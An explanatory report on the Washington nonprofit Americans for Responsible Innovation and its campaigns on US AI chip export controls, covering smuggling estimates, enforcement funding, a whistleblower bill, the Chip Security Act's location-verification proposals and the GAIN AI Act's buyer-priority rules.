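# Americans for Responsible Innovation and US export controls on AI chips

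## What is ARI, and why does it say the chip controls are leaking?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington nonprofit that lobbies Congress and federal agencies on artificial intelligence. One of its causes is the enforcement of US export controls on AI chips, which require companies such as Nvidia to get government permission before shipping their most powerful processors to China. ARI supports the controls but argues that too many chips reach China despite them. Since 2024 it has pressed Congress to spend more on the agency that enforces the rules and to reward people who report smuggling. It has also backed the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips end up, and the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips at issue, has fought both bills.

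Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a health technology entrepreneur, founded ARI in late 2023 and lead it as president and executive director. When ARI launched publicly in March 2024, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) listed export controls among the group's national security concerns and also listed present harms such as algorithmic bias. ARI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. In its 2024 tax filing, republished on the website Siviq, ARI reported that it had eight employees and that Carson worked ten hours a week without pay.

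The funding record of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) suggests that it is not the AI industry lobby some trade press has called it. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI states that it takes no money from for-profit corporations or non-US entities. It lists its supporters as Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and a few individuals, including its founders. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, and its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Under its old name, it recommended $3 million over two years for ARI. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* places the grant within its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The grant is large relative to ARI's total 2024 revenue of $5.24 million.

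But the public copy of such a tax filing does not name donors, so we have only ARI's word that it takes no corporate money. Carson also helps run Public First Action, a separate political group that received $20 million in February 2026 from Anthropic, an AI company that supports chip controls. That indirect tie to one AI company is hardly enough to make ARI the industry's lobby, given how much of its work on chips has opposed Nvidia.

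ARI's lobbying budget is modest by Washington standards but has grown. In its disclosure for the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000, partly to lobby on the appropriations bill that funds the Commerce Department. Its two registered lobbyists were a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former White House budget office official. By early 2026, its total spending since April 2024 had reached $2.81 million, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. Legis1's figures for individual lobbying firms are less reliable. It lists $140,000 in total for Navigators Global, but ARI reported paying the firm $240,000 in 2024 alone. ARI also has a related nonprofit, the Center for Responsible Innovation, which took in $4.63 million in 2024 according to Siviq, and a political action committee that files with the Federal Election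 Commission as ARI PAC (2026).

### How a chip export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It scores each chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak computing speed multiplied by the bit-length of each operation. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed an export licence for China, and some denser chips need one at lower scores. A licence is permission to ship a given product to a given buyer. The exporter applies and names the end user, the company that will run the chip. BIS then reviews the application with other departments, either under a standing policy of refusal or on its merits.

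The licence requirement still applies after a chip leaves the United States, so a Malaysian company also needs permission to resell one to China. Until late 2026, though, the first sale to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. The administration changed this on 16 November 2026, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). New rules require a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and forbid Chinese firms from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy.

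Three Nvidia products mark out the legal tiers. The scores below follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | Approximate score | Status for China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Nvidia designed it to fall under the threshold. The government imposed a licence requirement in April 2025 and agreed that summer to approve sales again. |
| H200 | 15,800 | BIS refused licences as a matter of policy until January 2026, when it moved to case-by-case review with conditions. |
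| Blackwell (B200) | 36,000 | Barred. The AI OVERWATCH Act, pending in early December 2026, would write the bar into law for at least 18 months. |

The H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20 on this measure, and a Blackwell chip is more than twice as powerful as an H200. Most of the reported smuggling into China in 2024 involved the H100, which has the same computing score as the H200 but less memory. The US government has since been willing to license the H200.

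Congress can change any of this by statute, but a chip bill needs floor time in both chambers, and few bills get it. Sponsors often try instead to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. A member can offer it as an amendment while an armed services committee drafts its chamber's version, or later on the floor, where leaders tend to bundle many amendments into one package. Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a single text. They may drop a measure that only one chamber adopted, especially if the committees with authority over export controls (Foreign Affairs in the House, Banking in the Senate) object to it.

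### How many chips get through

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the most cited figure in this debate is an estimate from a model. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They split two smuggling routes into factors, such as the number of vendors selling banned chips and the number each vendor sells in a year, and used press reports to set a plausible range for each factor. They then weighted the routes by probability and combined them. They also estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the computing capacity for training AI that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

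The press reports behind the estimate are fairly specific. One broker, for instance, handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they warn that some listings were probably fake. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, but they don't establish its size well. At one point the two researchers write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, which is too strong a claim when the estimate's distribution reaches down to 10,000. Open Philanthropy paid for the paper. It also funded ARI, which cited an earlier paper by Grunewald and Fist in its first letter to Congress.

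Court cases give firmer numbers for smaller quantities. The clearest conviction came from a Justice Department investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over the export and attempted export of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

The other large cases began with unproven charges. Early in 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had concealed the true destination of servers worth $390 million. In August 2025, American authorities arrested two people accused of shipping chips worth tens of millions of dollars. In November, prosecutors charged four men with routing chips through Malaysia and Thailand, with about $3.9 million in payments from China. The biggest case came in March 2026, when the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Super Micro Computer employees,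 including a co-founder of the server maker, for allegedly smuggling billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. That indictment accounts for most of the total value of the cases prosecutors have made public. All these cases involved common smuggling methods, mainly front companies in third countries and false paperwork.

BIS officials accept that the problem is large. David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on", and said it was among the agency's top enforcement priorities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told *Time* magazine in 2025 that his staff catch a significant amount and fear that it is "just the tip of the iceberg". Neither man gave a count. Their agency was asking for more money, which gave them a reason to stress the problem, but officials do not easily admit that their own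 controls leak, so their statements deserve some weight.

### ARI's campaign for enforcement

ARI's first move was a letter to House appropriators on 19 June 2024 supporting BIS's request for an extra $31.4 million in fiscal year 2025 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). It sent a similar letter to the Senate. BIS was issuing 40,000 licences a year, twice as many as in 2012, on a budget that had stayed flat since 2010 after inflation. ARI added that exports needing a licence had grown 126 percent since 2014, while all exports had grown 62 percent since 2010. The two figures start from different years, but using the same year would probably have widened the gap.

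ARI's longer explanation, *Bolstering National Security Via an Empowered Export Control Agency* (Robusto, 2024), set out what the money would buy. BIS ran its licensing and investigations on software from 2006 and 2008 that BIS itself said had serious security weaknesses. It also needed funds to keep full-time export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, whose posts had depended on temporary money for the war in Ukraine. House appropriators instead proposed a cut of $4.3 million. Congress eventually passed a full-year stopgap law that kept BIS at $191 million, without any of the increase ARI had sought.

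In January 2025 the group turned to the rules themselves, as the outgoing Biden administration prepared to issue the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into tiers, left close allies almost free to buy American AI chips and capped sales to most others. It also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed AI models. ARI wanted a strict version. In a statement that MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*, Carson argued that China would exploit every gap and that "Big Tech is going to whine and moan" whatever the rule contained. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

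In March 2025 the White House budget office announced that it would block about $3 billion in federal funds, including roughly $20 million for BIS, more than a tenth of the agency's budget. ARI protested in a letter to the budget director and the Commerce Department, which it shared with Axios, citing reports that BIS had just two inspection officers for all of China. But in June, Axios reported, Kessler told a House subcommittee that the president wanted $303 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, to pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents at home and to raise the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30. (Grunewald and Fist give the request as $313 million.) Congress added $44 million, the first real gain since ARI began asking but well under half the increase the White House had sought.

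In its August 2025 letter, ARI asked three congressional committees to hold a hearing on what Nvidia had known. The *Financial Times* had just reported that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China that year. ARI's questions, as MacKenzie summarised them in *ARI to Congress*, covered what Nvidia could see of the illegal resale of its chips, how it tracked the black market, and what responsibility a company bears for where its products go. ARI argued that the shell-company deals in that month's criminal case should have raised several of the red flags that BIS publishes for exporters. Carson found Nvidia's long-standing claim of "no evidence" of diversion hard to reconcile with the scale of the trade.

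The legal duty is weaker than the letter may suggest. As Grunewald and Fist explain, an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge but is reportedly reluctant to do so. A company that does minimal checking and learns little about its customers' customers is therefore fairly safe, and ARI's letter in effect attacked that arrangement. The hearing came more than a year later, after the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for passing Nvidia chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. He blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain, but *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* (Touchberry, 2026) reported that senators of both parties did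 not accept this explanation.

In April 2026 ARI supported the White House's request for a further $215 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. On top of the previous year's increase, that would bring the agency's budget to about $450 million, more than double what it was when ARI wrote its first letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published Carson's letter to the appropriators on 22 April, while Congress was still drafting the spending bill. Carson based his argument on smuggling, writing that recent Justice Department actions had "revealed" billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips, though indictments are only allegations and may not be proven in court.

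ARI used opinion polls even more loosely that spring. In *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*, Rocco wrote that the public strongly supported more money for BIS, then cited an ARI poll from the month before. That poll found that 75 percent of Americans want human judgement in decisions to use lethal force and that 76 percent worry about government surveillance with AI. Neither figure is about chips. A later ARI survey of Republican voters, which Rocco presented in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, dealt mainly with safety testing and audits of AI systems. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, provides better evidence in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*. In its June 2026 poll, between 60 and 66 percent of respondents supported each of three chip bills, and no more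 than 15 percent opposed any of them. Few respondents can have known the bills beforehand, so their answers probably reflect the pollster's one-sentence descriptions.

### Would money and informants stop the leak?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (H.R. 6322 in the House) is ARI's other remedy for weak enforcement. It would set up a programme inside BIS through which anyone, in any country, could report suspected chip smuggling confidentially, with protection from retaliation and a possible cash award. It is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth over $1 million. According to Grunewald and Fist, the SEC programme has helped to bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in spring 2026. The Senate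 unanimously passed its own version the following month, and ARI called on the full House to follow (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

There is a good case that BIS has too few resources. It had $55 million for all export enforcement in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist calculate that chip smugglers could probably spend more than fifteen times as much on their trade as BIS could on enforcing the AI chip controls. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, through which much of the smuggling runs. Informants could make up for some of this, because smuggling on this scale needs brokers, distributors and data-centre staff, any of whom might rather take a reward for reporting it than risk being caught. Grunewald and Fist argue that more funding for BIS and rewards for informants would both pay for themselves, since several of the reported cases from 2024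 could each have brought penalties above $200 million.

That last argument depends on collecting the penalties, which is feasible when the offender has assets in the United States but much less so when it is a shell company abroad. Awards come out of the penalties, so few informants will come forward if the money can't be collected. The programme should therefore work best against American server makers and distributors. The bill would also do little without the budget for agents to follow up tips.

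Nobody has measured how many chips an extra $100 million would keep out of China. The number of prosecutions will not show this, because a better-funded agency would bring more cases even if smuggling were falling. Some leaks are also legal, and only a change in the rules would close them. McGuire points out that American companies may still sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese firms located in the United States, and before November 2026 Chinese firms could lawfully rent computing power abroad on chips they could not import. If Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is right, about nine-tenths of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 came from sources other than smuggling, chiefly legal H20s and Huawei's own chips. They expected the smuggled share to rise once the H20 became harder to buy, but Washington has since reopened sales of the H20 and begun to license the H200.

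A more basic objection is that the controls themselves fail or do harm, so enforcing them better would not help. Some companies and experts argue that the controls shut American firms out of a huge market and push China to develop its own chips. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and that they must be accompanied by sustained investment in American research. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that "national security" is a cover for protecting American economic dominance.

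DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry around the start of 2025, is weaker evidence that the controls have failed than it looks, though critics often cite it. Grunewald and Fist note that DeepSeek trained those models on Nvidia H800s, which China could buy legally until October 2023 and which were only 10 to 30 percent less powerful than the versions on sale elsewhere. DeepSeek's founder complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that the company had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which no one may sell to China. If that is true, it is an embarrassment for BIS, but it also suggests that Chinese developers still want American chips enough to get them illegally.

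The claim that controls spur Chinese chipmaking is harder to answer, because better enforcement would tighten the restriction but also give China more reason to make its own chips. ARI does not address this claim in its letters to the appropriators. It assumes the controls are valuable and argues about the cost of enforcing them.

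## How would the Chip Security Act check where chips are, and can it work?

Extra agents and paid informants mostly help BIS find smugglers after the chips are gone. The Chip Security Act would add regular checks on the chips. The best-known technique, timing a signal between a server and a chip, can show quite reliably that a chip is not in China, but only if the chip responds. Since May 2025, the sponsors have rewritten the bill to accept weaker checks too.

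### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version of the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the House version six days later (Mulligan 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The original House text required location verification on every covered chip before export (House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*). On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga offered a still looser version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House of Representatives 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The table compares the three House versions, using the clauses of the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the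 Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026).

| | May 2025 bill | Committee text, March 2026 | June 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a study due after 210 days |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism that can reliably show whether the chip went to a banned destination | The same, in line with the study's recommendations |
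| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require such reports |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year; Commerce must require any it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years; Commerce may require them within two more | As in March, with the study repeated annually for three years |

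Much of the loosening came in July 2025, with the House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). It set the one-year deadline and listed the mechanisms that would count: periodic on-site audits, periodic certifications by an American company that keeps control of the chips, signals from the chip to a trusted server, and anything else the Commerce Department found good enough. An exporter could therefore comply without adding anything to the chip.

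The May 2025 bill would have required a licence holder to report only if it obtained credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with, so a company that asked few questions would have had little to report. The committee's March text would also have required a report if a chip stopped responding and was not fixed within a reasonable time, which would have removed much of the advantage of not asking. The June revision lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

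The range of products covered has narrowed too. The May 2025 bill covered chips in the main AI export-control classifications and computers containing them. The July draft allowed Commerce to limit coverage to products marketed for AI data centres, and the June revision requires Commerce to exclude anything not designed or marketed for a data centre.

The original bill had no clause on kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which might have led to a kill switch. The July draft dropped that study and added that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or undermine its cybersecurity. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The June revision keeps this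 clause but limits the cybersecurity part to mechanisms that "meaningfully" undermine it.

Under the clause, the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce to require one either. Supporters tend to describe the clause as a ban. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates its effect by claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The word "backdoor", meaning a hidden way into a system, does not appear in the text.

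### How a ping locates a chip

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Foster, a former physicist, described the chip's part in it as answering a cryptographic challenge, in S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). A check would run roughly like this:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
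2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of that chip's key has answered, and the random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
4. The server halves the delay and multiplies it by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

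If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Some radio links are faster than fibre, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away.

How useful that is depends on where the server is. For a server in Singapore, even the 1,500 km limit rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. But the same reading from a server in Hanoi does little to show that a chip is outside China, because much of southern China lies within 1,000 km.

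Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. Suppose two servers 1,400 km apart, roughly the distance from Singapore to Bangkok, each get a 10-millisecond reading. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 1,000 km of both. That leaves an area about 600 km wide and 1,400 km long, less than a fifth of the area one server would give. A third server off to one side would usually narrow it further.

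The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). To guarantee that accuracy over fibre, the exchange could take no more than about 0.8 milliseconds, including the chip's signing time, and landmark servers would have to be very close to each data centre. But BIS doesn't need that much precision to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

The delay gives only a maximum distance. Busy networks and indirect cable routes also slow replies, so honest customers with poor connections could set off false alarms even if their chips haven't moved. Making a chip seem closer than it is would be harder, because its owner cannot make a reply arrive early. If a smuggler in Shenzhen had an accomplice in Malaysia relay the challenge to a chip in China, the extra distance would measurably delay the reply.

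A smuggler would do better to extract the chip's secret key and load it onto a computer in Malaysia, or to keep the chip off the internet. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and someone has to go and find out which. A ping also can't identify who is using the chip, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting its computing power.

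### Who makes the case for it

ARI's published argument for the bill is thin. In July 2026, when news broke that Senate leaders would add three chip bills to the defence bill, Rocco explained the Chip Security Act in one sentence of *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Carson's quoted comment argued that the three bills together would help the government to counter foreign actors who try, "legally and illegally", to acquire American technology. The Chip Security Act deals only with illegal acquisition. Rocco also wrote that exported chips would be "equipped with location-verification mechanisms", which describes the May 2025 bill better than the one then before Congress. Still, the bill fits ARI's August 2025 complaint that Nvidia did not know enough about where its chips went.

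ARI's allies have made a fuller case. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote, arguing that it would make export controls more effective and put advanced chips further out of China's reach. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on AI risk, also argues that verification would help American exports. It says Washington could allow more sales to trusted buyers if it knew which chips had been diverted, instead of having to either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. The opening findings of the May 2025 bill contained the same argument, predicting "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries.

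Some of the bill's other supporters stand to profit from it. In June 2026 half a dozen companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A few months earlier GeoComply, a location-technology firm, had urged Congress in *The Chip Security Act* (2026) to make location verification a core part of export controls. These firms know the technology, so their view that it works deserves some weight, but their view that it should be compulsory deserves less because a mandate would bring them customers.

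### The industry's objections

Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the chips and in the systems that run on them, including allied countries' systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that Nvidia's data-centre chips can already prove their identity and configuration to a remote computer, and that a software update could let them prove their location too. It says the owner would control the software, which could not access the chip's computations or slow or stop the chip.

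That is a good answer for the kind of ping described above, since a program that signs a random number doesn't need to see anything else. The group's reply on privacy is weaker. It writes that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but every version of the bill since May 2025 lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply that information. Such a record would be worth stealing because it would show where the world's most powerful AI chips are.

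Nvidia also has some reason to fear that tracking would be a step towards a kill switch. Foster told Reuters in spring 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect.

Another objection is that foreign buyers would lose trust in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make the American "AI stack" look controlled by Washington. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the same worry as a question, and also asks whether technical controls can replace enforcement by institutions.

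The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the alternative, restricting whole regions, would alienate buyers more. BIS imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026, which suggests that this alternative is real. But the bill would not oblige BIS to relax any restriction once tracking is in place. Commerce would only send Congress recommendations, so a buyer in Malaysia could easily face both the licence requirement and the tracking.

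The cost depends mostly on the method. A software update can be copied cheaply to thousands of chips, whereas an audit needs people at each site, and BIS had only 12 officers abroad in mid-2025. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the burden would be small because the bill prescribes no method and chipmakers could adopt any that is technologically feasible. Chipmakers would have less freedom than this suggests, because Commerce would write the rule, and the June revision lets it demand different mechanisms from different companies and regions. But the revision also requires Commerce to analyse the costs before it acts, and lets it waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness.

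In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", and said they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

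Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he is one of the bill's lead sponsors and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But independent technical experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100. The Fund also quotes Nvidia as having called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

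The industry has a stronger argument about scale. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because companies that oppose deployment then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. That criticism is fair, but a prototype on a cooperative machine does not show how often the system would raise false alarms across many networks, or how well it would withstand people paid to defeat it. The trade associations also point out that many data centres are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, and so cannot answer a ping. The later versions of the bill address this by accepting audits and company attestations.

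### Is the later text too weak?

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, criticises those same alternatives from the other side, pointing out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but not for random or unannounced ones. A data centre that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce could require short-notice visits in its rule, but the bill does not make it do so.

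Rehman also complains that the bill would take effect too slowly. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the first requirement might not apply until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until about the end of 2030, with two years for the study and two more for the rule. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga gave this some support in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), where he credited "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration. Commerce could act before the deadlines, but it is short of staff and probably won't.

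Company attestations look like the weakest option, because a company would be vouching for its own chips. The bill limits the risk by reserving attestations mainly for American companies that keep continuous control of the hardware, such as a cloud provider running its own data centre in Malaysia. The June revision also allows attestations from any other entity that Commerce considers reliable.

A larger gap is that the June revision exempts chips inside the United States. A smuggler could buy chips there and ship them out under false papers without applying for a licence or arranging an audit. The law would apply to that export, but the smuggler is already breaking the law. Only a tracking function built into every chip, including those for American buyers, would be likely to catch such a shipment, and the bill does not require one.

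### What Nvidia already does

Nvidia has built its own tracking tool. In December 2025, *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl* (Szkutak, 2025) described software that monitors a chip's performance and can estimate its location from the delay in communication between servers. Nvidia released it as Fleet Intelligence. According to the investment site Parameter, at launch the tool was optional for customers, collected internet addresses as well as performance data, and could not shut a chip down. Internet addresses are easy to disguise, so the communication delay is more useful for locating chips.

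An optional tool does little against smuggling, because a front company won't install it. Nvidia changed its policy on 30 November 2026, days before Huang's Senate testimony. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips must now use Fleet Intelligence to show where each chip is. The records feed into BIS audits, and Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The new policy is close to what the bill would require, and it makes it hard to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible.

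Nvidia's approach is still much narrower than the bill. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 alone. The new rule applies to companies that rent out chips, but not to foreign buyers that run chips for their own use or to chips made by Nvidia's competitors. A customer that evades the rule breaks Nvidia's terms, whereas evading a requirement under the bill would violate export-control law.

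Nvidia could also drop the policy once Congress loses interest. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He did not endorse the Chip Security Act. Three days earlier, Nvidia had backed efforts in Congress to codify a different measure, the new rules on renting chips remotely.

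## Should American buyers be served before Chinese ones?

The GAIN AI Act, short for the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required Nvidia to offer American buyers the chips it could legally sell to China before selling them there. ARI argued that Nvidia could not make enough AI chips for everyone, so each one it sold to China left an American buyer waiting. That is true only if the Chinese and American orders compete for the same scarce parts or factory time, which was the case for some orders in 2025 and 2026 but not others.

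### What a seller would have had to do

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, filed the measure on 2 September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under their text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), a sale of covered chips to China would have gone like this:

1. The seller gives American buyers notice of the Chinese deal, including its price and quantity.
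2. Americans have at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller must give them preference.
3. The seller applies for an export licence and certifies that it took the first two steps. It also certifies that it has no backlog of American orders for the same or a comparable chip, that it cannot foresee the sale causing one or reducing production capacity for Americans, and that it is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.
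4. BIS must refuse any application that lacks the certification. If the certification is there, BIS still decides whether to grant the licence.

The same procedure would have applied to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to countries that host, or intend to host, military or intelligence facilities linked to an embargoed country.

The backlog condition was much stricter than the right of first refusal, and for a company with a full order book it came close to a ban. Suppose no American company wants Nvidia's H20, the weaker chip it designed for China, but several are waiting for Blackwells. If BIS judged the two chips comparable, Nvidia could not sell any H20s to China until it had filled the American orders for Blackwells.

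The amendment covered chips with a total processing performance of 2,400, or even 1,600, if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. It also covered chips with very fast memory or connections, including the H20. The better-known threshold of 4,800 appeared only in an opening "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, which urged the Commerce Department to refuse licences for chips at or above that score. The text that Banks and Warren filed would not have banned exports of such chips to every country or put European buyers behind American ones, although Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that the measure would do both.

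Representative John Moolenaar's version for the House, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), also included a score of 4,800 in the legal definition of a covered chip. This made little practical difference, because a chip with that score would need more than 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to escape the density test, far more than any Nvidia chip then on sale had.

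Banks and Warren introduced a revised measure as a separate bill on 6 November 2025, with four more senators, including Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. This bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), addressed several of the industry's complaints. A week earlier, Moolenaar and a Democratic colleague had introduced a similar bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

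| | September 2025 Senate amendment | November 2025 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Covered chips | Chips above the density or bandwidth thresholds | Adds any chip scoring 4,800 or more, but leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres |
| Sales that need a licence | Sales to every country except listed allies and partners | Sales to buyers located in a country of concern, or with headquarters or a parent company there |
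| What American buyers see | Price, quantity and other terms | A public notice, which need not reveal prices, contract terms or customers' names |
| Backlog | Not defined | Documented orders that the seller cannot fill within normal delivery times |
| Forecast of future shortages | No time limit | The 12 months after the sale |
| American companies' own chips abroad | No new exemption | No licence needed for "trusted" companies outside countries of concern |

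To count as trusted, a company would have had to keep most of its computing power in the United States, pass security checks and limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent. The bill also tightened the rules by treating chips as comparable if they had a similar production process or supply, so a queue for Blackwells could more clearly have blocked the sale of an older chip.

### ARI's scarcity argument

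ARI made its full case on 9 September 2025, in a letter to Senate leaders that Carson signed with Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group. They argued that chips for China use the same high-bandwidth memory, substrates and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit) as chips for Americans (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Some analysts expected packaging to stay in short supply through 2028, and in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell output about a year ahead. The US government had since allowed sales of the H20 to China again. MacKenzie pointed out in *ARI, American Compass Urge Senate to Keep GAIN AI Act in NDAA* that Nvidia was also developing a stronger chip for China, the B30A. Carson and Cass argued that more sales to China would leave smaller American buyers waiting longer whenever demand peaked.

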